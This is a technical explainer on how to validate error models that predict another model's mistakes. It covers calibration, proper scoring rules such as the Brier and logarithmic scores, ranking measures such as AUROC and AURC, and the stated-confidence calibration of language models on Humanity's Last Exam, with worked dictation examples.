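# How to validate models that predict their own errors

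## What an error model is and what it claims

An error model is trained to estimate how wrong the output of another model, called the base model, is likely to be. The two may share almost all their parameters, or they may be separate programs from separate developers. The error model has to give its estimate before anyone knows the right answer. Engineers use these estimates to choose which outputs a person should check, which questions to pass to a stronger and more expensive system, and which new examples to pay someone to label. Other names for error models in the literature include loss predictors, confidence scores, correctness probes, and self-assessment models. An error model can itself be wrong, so its estimates also need to be checked.

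In phone dictation, for example, the base model is a speech recogniser, which turns speech into text. An error model gives each message a score, and the phone underlines messages with high scores so that the speaker checks them. The realised error is the number of wrong words, which anyone can count once the speaker has corrected the text. *Loss Prediction* (2021) describes a similar error model for speech recognition. It takes as input the recogniser's hidden states, the intermediate numbers computed while turning sound into text, and estimates the recogniser's loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce. The researchers wanted to use the estimates to pick recordings for further training.

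### Four common forms

A loss-prediction head is a small network that developers attach to the base model and train beside it. *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (2024) describes a simple version for an image classifier. The classifier turns each image into a representation, a long list of numbers, which the head takes as input. The head learns to predict the classifier's loss on the image, which is known during training, by minimising the squared difference between the two. The training code treats the loss as a fixed number here, because otherwise training could reduce the head's error by moving the classifier's loss towards the prediction. In *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, Yoo and Kweon (2019) proposed an early design whose head takes input from several layers of the base model. A head's output is in the units of whatever loss the developers chose. In *When does a predictor know its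 own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) give the example of Segment Anything, a model that traces the outlines of objects in images. Its extra head estimates intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover, so a high number means a good output.

A correctness classifier is usually a separate model trained to predict whether an answer is right or wrong. For *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) collected questions, a language model's answers, and verdicts on those answers from a second language model that had the reference solutions. They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on roughly 10,000 of these examples to reply "yes" or "no" when asked whether the answer was correct. The classifier's output is the probability it assigns to "yes". In one variant, the classifier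 receives only the question and estimates whether the language model will answer it correctly. In another, a single classifier covers eight language models and is given the name of the one that wrote the answer.

Probes are simpler models, small classifiers or regressions that researchers fit to a network's activations (its internal numbers) without changing the network. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded language models' activations at the last word-piece of a question, before the models answered. They averaged the activations over questions that the model went on to answer correctly, and separately over those it got wrong. If w is the "right" average minus the "wrong" average and μ is the point halfway between them, a new question with activations h scores (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, its distance from μ along the line from "wrong" to "right".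 The score has no unit and is not a probability, as the researchers point out. Probes can also return probabilities. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic regressions to single right-or-wrong outcomes and ordinary linear regressions to success rates.

The last form needs no access to the network. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the prompt asks for an answer to a multiple-choice question and a probability from 0 to 100 that the answer is right. The models had no training target for that probability, but training can supply one. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training in which a model that states confidence p receives a reward of 2p − p² if its answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2pq − p², which is largest when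 the stated confidence p equals q.

One base model can have several of these forms, and they need not agree. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the direction in a model's activations that carries information about accuracy with the direction that carries its stated confidence. The two were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. A good result for a probe is therefore no evidence about the same model's stated confidence.

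### The ladder of inputs

What an error model can detect depends on the information it receives. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels, each adding to the one before. At the first level, the error model receives only the base model's prediction, such as the probability a classifier gave to its answer. The self-entropy predictor needs only this prediction, from which it computes the expected loss of a probabilistic model if its stated probabilities were true. At the second level, the error model also receives the input. At the third, it also receives a representation of the input, which may be internal (computed by the base model while making its prediction) or external (from another network or a human expert).

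An internal representation is convenient for an error model but adds no new information, because a sufficiently powerful error model could recompute it from the input. External information can be new. Gollakota and colleagues imagine a network that screens X-rays for a disease, and a hospital whose error model can also read the doctor's observations and the patient's history, which it could not compute from the X-ray alone.

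Loss heads and most probes read the base model's internal representations. A correctness classifier that runs on a different language model uses an external representation. The probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues don't fit neatly on the ladder because they run before the base model answers, so they have an internal representation but no prediction.

### Realised, expected and reducible error

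Realised error is the error in a single output, while expected error is the average error for an input over the answers that could turn out to be right. For example, a speaker might mumble a number that means "fifteen" half the time and "fifty" the other half, and the recogniser always writes "fifty". The realised error is zero if the speaker meant "fifty" and one wrong word if the speaker meant "fifteen", but the expected error is half a word in both cases. An error model that predicts half a word is correct, even though its prediction never equals the realised error.

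Language models add another source of chance because they can give different answers to the same question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used this to build a training target. They drew 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training set received 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the best prediction for that question was a two-thirds probability of "I know". This target is an average over the answers the model might give. It measures only the chance that the model is right, which doesn't show that the model understands the question. Kadavath and colleagues cite an example from Owain Evans, in which a model that names integers at random is right about three times in four when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100.

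Such averages are estimates. Lugoloobi and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from small models but only five from a larger one, because of the expense. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the typical sampling error in the measured success rate is about 0.07 with 50 answers and 0.22 with five. Part of any disagreement between an error model and a measured success rate is therefore noise in the measurement.

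A better base model could remove only part of the expected error. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula for a model that predicts a number and is scored by squared error. At input x, the expected error is σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))², where f(x) is the prediction, and μ(x) and σ²(x) are the mean and variance of the true values. If the true values average 10 with a variance of 4, and the model predicts 13, the expected error is 4 + 9 = 13. More data or a better model could remove the 9, which is called the reducible part, or epistemic uncertainty. The 4 is irreducible, or aleatoric. Lahlou and colleagues train an error model on the total and subtract an estimate of the irreducible part. When they have no such estimate, they use the total as a cautious estimate of the reducible part.

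The right quantity depends on the use. Somebody deciding whether to trust the mumbled "fifty" needs the total expected error. Somebody choosing recordings to learn from would waste effort on the mumble, however high its expected error, because more recordings of the same sound would not show which word was meant. Whether an error is irreducible also depends on the inputs available. If the speaker's calendar showed an appointment at 3.15, a recogniser with access to it could resolve the ambiguity.

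### Four claims and their tests

Suppose now that the dictation error model returns 0.2 for a message. Its developers could mean four different things.

They could mean that about 20% of the words are wrong, which is a claim about the size of the error. Testing it requires counting the wrong words in many messages and comparing the counts with the predictions, in the same units. An error model that predicts 20% where the measured average is 5% fails this test, even if it never predicts less error for a worse message than for a better one.

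A score of 0.2 could mean a 20% chance that the message contains a mistake. A single message can't refute that, so the tester has to gather the messages that scored 0.2 and check whether about one in five contains a mistake. A model is calibrated if, among cases with the same predicted error, the average measured error matches the prediction. Xiao and colleagues define calibration for confidence in the same way, so answers with 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time. When an output can only be right or wrong, the expected error is the probability of being wrong, so the claims about size and probability are the same.

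*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a constant prediction to show that calibration alone can be nearly worthless. If the recogniser gets 80% of messages fully right, an error model that always predicts a 0.2 chance of error is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which messages contain errors.

Picking out the bad messages requires only ranking, the claim that a message with a score of 0.2 is more likely to be wrong than one with a score of 0.1. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking just as good, which is why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues could evaluate a score that has no unit. The usual measure is AUROC, which *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) describes as the probability that a randomly chosen correct output receives a lower uncertainty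 score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Finally, the number may be used to make a decision. The phone sends every message that scores below 0.3 without review and holds back the rest. An error model with such a threshold is a monitor. We test it by counting the mistakes among the messages it let through and measuring the share it held back. Lugoloobi and colleagues use their probes for a related decision, routing each mathematics problem to one of several models. A monitor can perform badly despite an excellent ranking if its threshold is badly placed. A developer with enough labelled cases can set a good threshold even on scores that can't be interpreted as probabilities.

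### Held-out data and unfamiliar inputs

All these tests need data that neither model has trained on. A recogniser trained repeatedly on the same thousand recordings makes almost no mistakes on them, so an error model fitted to those recordings would predict few mistakes everywhere. Lahlou and colleagues warn that using errors from the training set leads to such underestimates, and they fit their error model to errors on held-out examples. The warning is relevant to loss heads, which developers by design train on the base model's own training examples. The error model also needs its own test set. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, used 70% of each dataset to fit their classifier, 5% to adjust its probabilities and 25% to evaluate it.

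Held-out data usually comes from the same source as the training data, whereas an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data the base model was trained on. A strong regional accent would be OOD for a speech recogniser trained only on newsreaders. An input can also be familiar to the base model but new to the error model, as in many experiments on language models. Kadavath and colleagues trained an error model on trivia questions and tested it on arithmetic. Its ranking was almost as good as when the training data included arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.928 against 0.987, but its probabilities were much less accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.194 against 0.042, where lower is better and a constant answer of one half scores 0.25. On a task of guessing the last word of a passage, the ranking was worse too, with an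 AUROC of 0.606 against 0.853.

### The evidence on offer

The most direct evidence comes from comparing predicted errors with measured ones, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues did when they scored the stated confidence of 15 language models against the right answers. Many papers report a ranking or correlation score instead. Others test the error model on a proxy task, such as choosing which examples to label, the task for which Yoo and Kweon built their loss head. Theorists prove results about when an error model can improve on the base model's own probabilities. Other researchers compare the error model with simpler predictors, even one as simple as the length of the question. Some evidence also comes from new data and everyday use, as with the confidence score that AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, attaches to its output.

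## Direct comparison of predicted and measured error

The simplest way to test an error model is to measure the base model's errors and compare them with the predictions. Meteorologists check rain forecasts in the same way. The test is easy to run but harder to interpret, because single outcomes depend partly on chance and some common scores are misleading.

### The procedure

A developer first fixes the base model's weights, prompt and any other settings that affect its answers. If she retrained it partway through, its errors would change and the earlier predictions would no longer apply. She keeps the error model fixed too. She runs both models on labelled inputs that were not in either model's training data, and stores each predicted error before anyone grades the output. She then measures the errors by comparing each output with its label, and either computes the loss or marks the output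 right or wrong. Finally, she scores the predicted errors against the measured ones, and calculates what a constant prediction would have scored on the same outputs.

When the error model predicts an amount of error, the usual score is the mean squared error. If gᵢ is the predicted error for output i, Lᵢ is the realised error, and there are n outputs, then

MSE = (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − Lᵢ)²

Gollakota and colleagues judge loss predictors by the long-run average of the squared difference between predicted and measured loss. This mean squared error is hard to interpret without knowing how much the losses vary. Always predicting the average loss gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of the losses, so an error model that scores the same is no better than a constant. Squaring also gives great weight to a few large losses that are poorly predicted. One output with a loss of 10 and a prediction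 of 2 adds 64 to the sum, as much as 6,400 outputs whose predictions are each off by 0.1.

For outputs that are simply right or wrong, the realised error is 0 or 1 and the prediction is a probability of being wrong. The mean squared error is then the Brier score. Suppose a base model produces ten outputs, three of them wrong:

| Output | Predicted probability of error | Result | Squared difference | Squared difference for a constant 0.30 |
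|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | right | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.10 | right | 0.0100 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.15 | right | 0.0225 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.20 | right | 0.0400 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.25 | right | 0.0625 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.30 | wrong | 0.4900 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.40 | right | 0.1600 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.55 | right | 0.3025 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.70 | wrong | 0.0900 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.90 | wrong | 0.0100 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.36 | 30% wrong | 0.119 | 0.210 |

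The error model's Brier score is 0.119, about 43% lower than the 0.21 from always predicting the 30% error rate. The constant prediction has a slight advantage because it uses the error rate of these same ten outputs, which nobody would know beforehand.

Ten outputs are far too few to show whether the error model's lead is real. Almost all of the lead comes from outputs 9 and 10. The average lead is 0.091 per output, and its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error in that average) is about 0.065, so chance could easily explain the result. With the same spread of differences, 1,000 outputs would reduce the standard error to about 0.0065, and chance could not plausibly explain a lead of 0.091.

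### Proper scoring rules

Some obvious alternatives to squared differences give badly misleading scores. One is the absolute difference between the prediction and the outcome. If the true chance of error is below one half, this difference is smallest on average for a prediction of zero, which means that the base model is never wrong. On the ten outputs, a constant prediction of zero averages 0.30, close to the error model's 0.28 and much better than the 0.42 for a constant prediction of 0.30, the actual error rate.

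The Brier score doesn't have this fault. If an output has a true chance q of being wrong and the error model predicts p, the average squared difference is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is smallest when p = q, just as the training reward for stated confidence was largest there. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means that an error model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging.

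Another proper scoring rule is the logarithmic score, or negative log-likelihood. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the error model gave to what happened. Lower scores are again better, and on the ten outputs the error model averages 0.38 and the constant 0.61. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. If the predicted probability of error is zero and the output turns out wrong, the sum of squared differences grows by 1, but the logarithmic score becomes infinite.

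The logarithmic score also works for base models that predict quantities, such as the distance to an object. For these, the error model often supplies a standard deviation σ, which is the typical size of the error. If the actual error is Δ and errors follow a bell curve, the score is ½[Δ²/σ² + ln(2πσ²)]. The first term is large when σ is too small for the error that occurred, and the second grows with σ, so the score also penalizes inflated estimates of σ.

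Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, show how strongly this score can react. They trained an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions they combined, on data with a gap, then tested it on inputs that included the gap. Its logarithmic score was 36.4, while the true probabilities would have scored −1.6. This sensitivity is useful when testing a robot that relies on σ to keep clear of people, because the test needs to react to confident misses. But if a few labels in the test set are wrong, those few cases can decide the result.

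### Noisy outcomes and the missing ground truth

Some people object that uncertainty has no ground truth. If a model predicts a 30% chance that output 6 is wrong, researchers can observe whether the output is wrong, but not the 30% chance itself. On this view, researchers can't test an error estimate directly and have to use a proxy task instead.

The observation is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Let e be the expected error at an input x, L the realised error and g the prediction. The gap between prediction and outcome has two parts, g − L = (g − e) + (e − L). Square this and average over the outcomes that could occur at x. The cross term, 2(g − e)(e − L), averages to zero, because the average of L is e by definition. What remains is

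average of (g − L)² = (g − e)² + variance of L

The first term on the right is the squared distance between the prediction and the expected error, which is what a tester wants to know. The second term is label noise, which no error model that uses only x can reduce. When outputs are scored as either right or wrong, this noise equals e(1 − e).

In the dictation example, the recogniser is wrong half the time on the mumbled "fifty", so e = 0.5. An error model that predicts 0.5 has a squared difference of 0.25 whether the recogniser is right or wrong. One that predicts 0.2 has a squared difference of 0.04 when the recogniser is right and 0.64 when it is wrong, an average of 0.34. The two models' averages differ by 0.09, which is the squared difference between 0.2 and 0.5.

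Now compare any two error models, g₁ and g₂, on the same base model and the same data. Both scores contain the same noise term, and subtraction removes it:

average of (g₁ − L)² − average of (g₂ − L)² = average of (g₁ − e)² − average of (g₂ − e)²

Anyone with labelled data can estimate the left side. The right side is the comparison that, according to the objection, cannot be made. So a tester can find out which of two error models is closer to the true expected error without observing the expected error of any input. One of the two models can be a constant. Gollakota and colleagues define the advantage of a loss predictor as this kind of difference, with the self-entropy predictor as the other model.

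The noise cancels on average, but some of it remains in any one test set. For a single output, the difference between the two squared gaps is g₁² − g₂² − 2L(g₁ − g₂). The outcome L is multiplied by the difference between the two predictions, so outputs on which the error models agree add no noise. For example, output 6 has the largest entry in the error model's column of the table, 0.49, but the constant has the same entry, so the two cancel. This is a good reason to test both error models on the same outputs rather than on separate samples.

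If one error model has information that the other lacks, such as a patient's history, the derivation still holds as long as x stands for everything that either of them receives. But both must be tested on the same base model, because the noise depends on how often the base model fails. Always predicting the base model's error rate gives a Brier score of 0.0196 if the base model is wrong 2% of the time, and 0.25 if it is wrong half the time. An error model that scores 0.018 on the first base model therefore improves on that constant prediction much less than one that scores 0.15 on the second.

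The objection still partly applies when we test only one error model and want to know how far it is from perfect. If all ten predictions in the table were exactly the true probabilities, the expected Brier score would be 0.161, with chance variation of about 0.06 either way. The observed score was 0.119, so the outcomes happened to fall closer to the predictions than we would expect even from a perfect model. The score therefore doesn't measure how far the predictions are from the true probabilities.

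In *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles*, Kellner and Ceriotti (2024) put the logarithmic score on a scale where a constant estimate equal to the base model's typical error scores 0% and a hypothetical model that predicts the exact size of every error scores 100%. A score below 0% is a sign of poor calibration. They don't expect any error model to get near 100%, because predicting the size of each error is almost as hard as correcting it.

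Another way to estimate (g − e)² is to observe two outcomes for the same input. If their errors, L₁ and L₂, are independent, the average of (g − L₁)(g − L₂) is (g − e)², with no noise term. For a language model whose answers vary, a tester can produce such pairs by asking each question twice. For the mumble, she would need a second speaker who made the same sound, and most data has no such repeats. It is even harder to isolate the part of the error that a better base model could remove, which requires assumptions or data beyond an ordinary test set.

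In many tests, the error is not random. When a mathematics question has one right answer and the base model always gives the same reply, the expected error is 0 or 1, and an ideal error model would predict it exactly. To do that for every question, the error model would need to be able to check every answer. The apparent noise in such a test comes from the limits of what the error model can work out. A real error model gives the same prediction to many questions that it cannot distinguish, and the derivation applies to each such group just as it does to a single input.

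### Calibration error and its traps

To measure calibration, the tester sorts outputs into bins by predicted error, then compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of its outputs that were wrong. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root of the result, so large gaps count for more.

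Like the constant 0.2 for dictation, a constant 0.30 for the ten outputs is perfectly calibrated, so both measures are zero. The error model in the table has a positive calibration error however the tester draws the bins, although it is much the better guide to which outputs are wrong. The Brier score gets the order right because it also contains something that calibration error leaves out. When outputs fall into groups that share a prediction, it equals

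average of (prediction − group's error rate)² + average of (group's error rate) × (1 − group's error rate)

The first part measures calibration, and the second measures how mixed the groups are. The constant puts all ten outputs into one group with a 30% error rate, so its first part is 0 and its second is 0.21. Suppose another error model predicted 0 for outputs 1 to 5 and 0.6 for outputs 6 to 10. None of the first five and three of the last five are wrong, so its calibration would also be perfect, and calibration error alone couldn't distinguish it from the constant. Its Brier score would be lower, at 0.12.

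Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, built artificial datasets of 5,000 predictions each to see which failures the common tests detect. One test for predicted quantities divides the variance of the errors by the average squared uncertainty, and the result should be close to 1. It was 0.98 with correct uncertainties and still 0.98 after Pernot shuffled the uncertainties among the predictions. A stricter test divides each error by its own uncertainty and takes the variance of the results, which should also be close to 1. This test detected the shuffling, with a value of 53.8, but it missed two other failures. It gave 1.02 when the uncertainties were scattered at random around their average, and 1.00 when every prediction had the same uncertainty. Pernot calls average calibration a minimal requirement, because estimates that are too high can offset others that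 are too low.

Calibration error also depends on how the outputs are binned. If all ten outputs in the table go into one bin, the average prediction is 0.36, the error rate is 0.30 and the expected calibration error is 0.06. With the same predictions and outcomes, two bins of five give 0.09, five bins of two give 0.23, and ten bins of one give 0.28. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within wide bins, while in narrow bins chance variation counts as miscalibration. A calibration error reported without its binning is therefore incomplete.

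The measured error rate in a bin varies less by chance when the bin holds more outputs. Suppose an error model is perfectly calibrated and a bin holds 20 outputs, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. The measured error rate will typically differ from 20% by about 9 percentage points. With 2,000 outputs, the typical difference is under one point. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore often show a calibration error of a few points on a test set of 200 outputs, and a difference of that size between two small studies may be due to chance.

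Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues computed several scores on test sets of between 8 and 65,536 items and concluded that calibration error was the most stable and the easiest to interpret. Their version, for predicted quantities, checks, for example, whether 10% of the true values fall below the model's predicted 10th percentile. But an insensitive score can also be stable. On one of their artificial datasets, in which the noise varied from input to input, the calibration error was 0.0001 for the ensemble, a second kind of model and the true probabilities. The logarithmic score was −0.109 for the ensemble and −0.099 for the second model, both worse than the −0.147 for the true probabilities.

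Even with unlimited data, a model can look well calibrated overall while its predictions are wrong for particular groups of inputs. Suppose the dictation error model predicts a 20% chance of a mistake for each of 1,000 messages, half spoken in quiet rooms and half in the street. If 10% of the quiet messages and 30% of the street messages contain mistakes, the overall rate is 20% and the calibration looks perfect, but the prediction is too high for the quiet messages and too low for the street messages. Pernot distinguishes consistency, which is calibration among cases with the same predicted uncertainty, from adaptivity, which is calibration among cases with similar inputs. A tester who has stored only predictions and errors can check consistency but not adaptivity, so it helps to also record some facts about each input, such as where the speaker was.

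An error model may need little skill to predict measured loss perfectly. Gollakota and colleagues point out that a classifier which gives every case a probability of one half has a squared loss of exactly 0.25, whatever the right answer is. An error model that always predicts 0.25 then predicts the loss perfectly, though the classifier may be worthless. Validation reports should include the base model's performance alongside any score for its error model.

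### Calibration of current language models

Researchers usually test a language model's calibration using the confidence it states. One large source of figures is the benchmark described in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects. Experts wrote the questions, and each has a known, easily checked answer that a quick web search won't find. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, each model gives an answer and states its confidence, and OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answer with the reference solution. Scale Labs then computes an RMS calibration error from the stated confidence, where 0 is perfect.

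In November 2026, the most accurate entry on the leaderboard answered 54.80% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39. The second most accurate answered 46.50% correctly and had a calibration error of 20, the lowest of any entry. In August 2025, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page listed 33 results. The highest accuracy was 25.32%, with a calibration error of 50, and 26 of the 33 results had calibration errors above 70.

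Calibration errors have clearly fallen, but partly because accuracy has risen. A model whose stated confidence is always 90% has a calibration error of about 85 when it gets 5% of the questions right, and about 40 when it gets half of them right. It is fairer to compare each model's calibration error with that of an equally accurate model whose stated confidence is always 100%, which would be about 100 minus the accuracy. The table makes this comparison for Scale AI's May 2026 figures, as reproduced in Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

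| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Calibration error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 92 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 95 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 96 |

By this measure Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was barely better calibrated than a model that claims certainty every time. GPT-5.4 Pro, with nearly the same accuracy, did considerably better. The leader of November 2026 was also only modestly better than constant certainty, with an error of 39 compared with about 45. The entry with an error of 20 was much better, since constant certainty at its accuracy would give about 54.

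That result still doesn't show that the model's confidence is higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones. The model could reach a calibration error near zero by giving 46.5% confidence on every question. Scale Labs describes a well-calibrated model as one whose average confidence is close to its accuracy, and a constant 46.5% meets that standard. A Brier score computed from the same answers would help show whether the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because at this accuracy a calibrated constant scores about 0.249 and a model that separated them would score lower.

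The choice of questions also makes the models look worse than they would elsewhere. A question with a written answer went to human reviewers only if several leading language models had all answered it wrongly, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this stage. This kind of selection can make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If a perfectly calibrated model claims 90% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong, an examiner who keeps only those 100 will measure 90% confidence and 0% accuracy. The effect is strongest for the models used in the filtering and weaker for later ones, which share only some of their mistakes. Wrong answers in the official key would add to the apparent overconfidence.

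The leaderboard provides good evidence that most of these models' stated confidence is unreliable on very hard questions, but much less evidence about how far to trust the same models with ordinary work.

### The case for direct measurement, and its costs

Measuring error directly tests the developer's claim in its own units, without assuming that success at some other task carries over. A tester can also reuse one file of predicted and realised errors to compute proper scores and calibration, ranking measures such as AUROC and AURC, and the mistakes that a monitor would let through at any threshold. If the file includes facts about the inputs, she can later examine groups that nobody thought of at first.

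The obvious drawback of direct comparison is that it needs labels. Kellner and Ceriotti work with models that predict the energies and forces of groups of atoms, using less computation than quantum-mechanical calculations. Measuring each error requires the calculation that the model exists to replace, but a test needs only a sample. A developer with 10,000 outputs, of which 500 have a high predicted error, could label all 500 and a random 500 of the remaining 9,500. She would then count each output in the random sample 19 times, so that the results describe the full 10,000. Each mistake in that sample also counts 19 times, which makes the estimate of mistakes among outputs with low predicted error rather imprecise.

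When errors are rare, comparing predicted and measured error takes many labelled outputs. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 language models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time, so each would get about 11 to 22 answers wrong in one run through the prompts, too few to compare predicted and measured error across even a handful of bins. At an error rate of 2%, a tester needs about 5,000 labelled outputs to collect 100 mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of the outputs a monitor accepts is wrong, she needs about 3,000 accepted outputs in a row without a mistake.

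A single run can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Kelly and colleagues grouped their prompts into families of four related ones. The top five models scored 100% when one success in a family was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed every time. Repeated runs therefore reveal more errors, but they require more grading. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so testing an error model on these prompts would mostly show how well it predicts visual errors.

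Users sometimes need the error of a quantity that combines many outputs, which a test on individual outputs doesn't measure. Kellner and Ceriotti give the example of averages over a long simulation, in which the model predicts the energy of a series of atomic arrangements. If 1,000 predictions each have a typical error of 1 unit, the error of their average is about 0.03 units when the errors are independent, but 1 unit when they all have the same size and direction. An error model could be right about each individual prediction in both cases, so the tester has to measure the error of the average itself.

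Some tasks have outcomes that come late. A bank that predicts defaults on thirty-year loans will have replaced its model many times before the last borrower pays off the loan. The bank can test its error model on missed payments in the first year instead, but an error model that does well on those may not do well on defaults.

The monitor itself can prevent some outcomes from being observed. If the bank refuses every applicant whom its monitor marks as risky, it never learns which of them would have repaid, and its records cover only accepted applicants. It could lend to a small random share of the rejected applicants and see who repays, at the cost of some bad loans. A hospital can't do the same with drug doses that its monitor has flagged as dangerous.

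## Ranking and correlation scores

Many papers on error models report how well the predictions sort outputs from safest to riskiest, but never compare predicted and measured errors in the same units. A good ranking is enough for some users. An editor with time to check 50 of the day's 1,000 dictated messages wants the 50 most likely to contain mistakes, and doesn't care whether the model gave them scores of 0.3 or 0.9. But ranking scores don't show whether a predicted error is the right size, and they are easy to misread when two studies use different base models or data.

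### AUROC and the risk–coverage curve

To compute AUROC, a tester pairs every wrong output with every right one, counts the pairs in which the wrong output has the higher predicted error, and divides by the total number of pairs. A tie counts as half. The table of ten outputs in the previous section has three wrong outputs and seven right ones, which makes 21 pairs. Two of the wrong outputs, 9 and 10, have higher predictions than all seven right outputs, which gives 14 correctly ordered pairs. The third, output 6, has a prediction of 0.30, which is higher than the predictions for outputs 1 to 5 but lower than those for outputs 7 and 8, so it adds 5 more. The error model orders 19 of the 21 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 19/21, or 0.905.

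An AUROC is imprecise when mistakes are rare. By a common approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.014 if 1,000 outputs include 500 mistakes, and about 0.06 if they include only 20.

The risk–coverage curve is closer to how people use a monitor. Suppose the phone accepts the outputs with the lowest predicted errors and sends the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of outputs it accepts, and selective risk is the average loss among them. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the formula

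selective risk = average of (loss × g) / average of g

where g is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one. If the loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among accepted outputs. The formula also works for other losses, such as the share of wrong words in a message. AURC is the area under the curve, which for a small test set is the average risk as the phone accepts one more output at a time:

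| Outputs accepted | Mistakes among them | Error rate | Error rate with a perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Average over all ten rows (AURC) | | 0.096 | 0.065 |

A random ordering would average 0.30. Even a perfect ordering can't reach zero, because a phone that accepts nine of the ten outputs must accept at least two of the three mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give the general limit in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* If the base model's accuracy is a, the accepted outputs can all be right as long as coverage is at most a. At a higher coverage c, their accuracy is at most a/c. The area between this limit and the actual curve is the excess AURC, which is 0.096 − 0.065 = 0.031 for the ten outputs.

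An error model can fall short of that limit even if all its predicted probabilities are correct. Rabanser and Papernot list chance in the outcomes themselves as one of several causes of the gap. If the ten predictions in the table were exactly the true probabilities of error, and a very large test set contained equal numbers of outputs at each level, the AUROC would be about 0.81. It would fall short of 1 because some outputs with a 10% chance of error would be wrong and some with a 70% chance would be right. A reader therefore can't tell from an AUROC of 0.81 alone whether it is the best anyone could achieve with the same information or leaves a lot of room for improvement.

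### Blindness to scale

Halving every prediction in the table does not change the order of the outputs, so the AUROC is still 0.905 and the AURC is still 0.096. But the average prediction falls from 0.36 to 0.18, although 30% of the outputs are wrong, and the Brier score worsens from 0.119 to 0.160. A developer who reported only AUROC and AURC could not tell the original error model from the halved one. Neither score can support a claim about how large an error is or how probable a mistake is.

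Developers often adjust a model's confidence scores to match its measured accuracy, but this rarely makes the model better at choosing which outputs to hold back. Rabanser and Papernot point out that most of these adjustments stretch or shrink the scale and rarely change the order of the scores. In their experiments, temperature scaling, a common adjustment, improved calibration but not ranking. To improve the ranking, a developer needs new information or a better error model.

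Ranking can improve while calibration gets worse. In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) trained groups of ten neural networks to predict the energies of molecules. In one test, they trained the networks on the lower-energy half of each molecule's arrangements and tested them on higher-energy arrangements. The uncertainty estimates ranked errors better on the unfamiliar arrangements than on the familiar ones, but their calibration error was about four times as high. It was about seven times as high for networks that had first trained on less accurate energies, which take less computation to calculate.

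Tolloso and colleagues explain that the errors on high-energy arrangements were larger and therefore easier to rank, but the models badly underestimated their size. Recalibration on familiar arrangements did not fix the underestimation. A reader who saw only the ranking score would conclude that the estimates had become more trustworthy on high-energy arrangements, where their error bars were worst.

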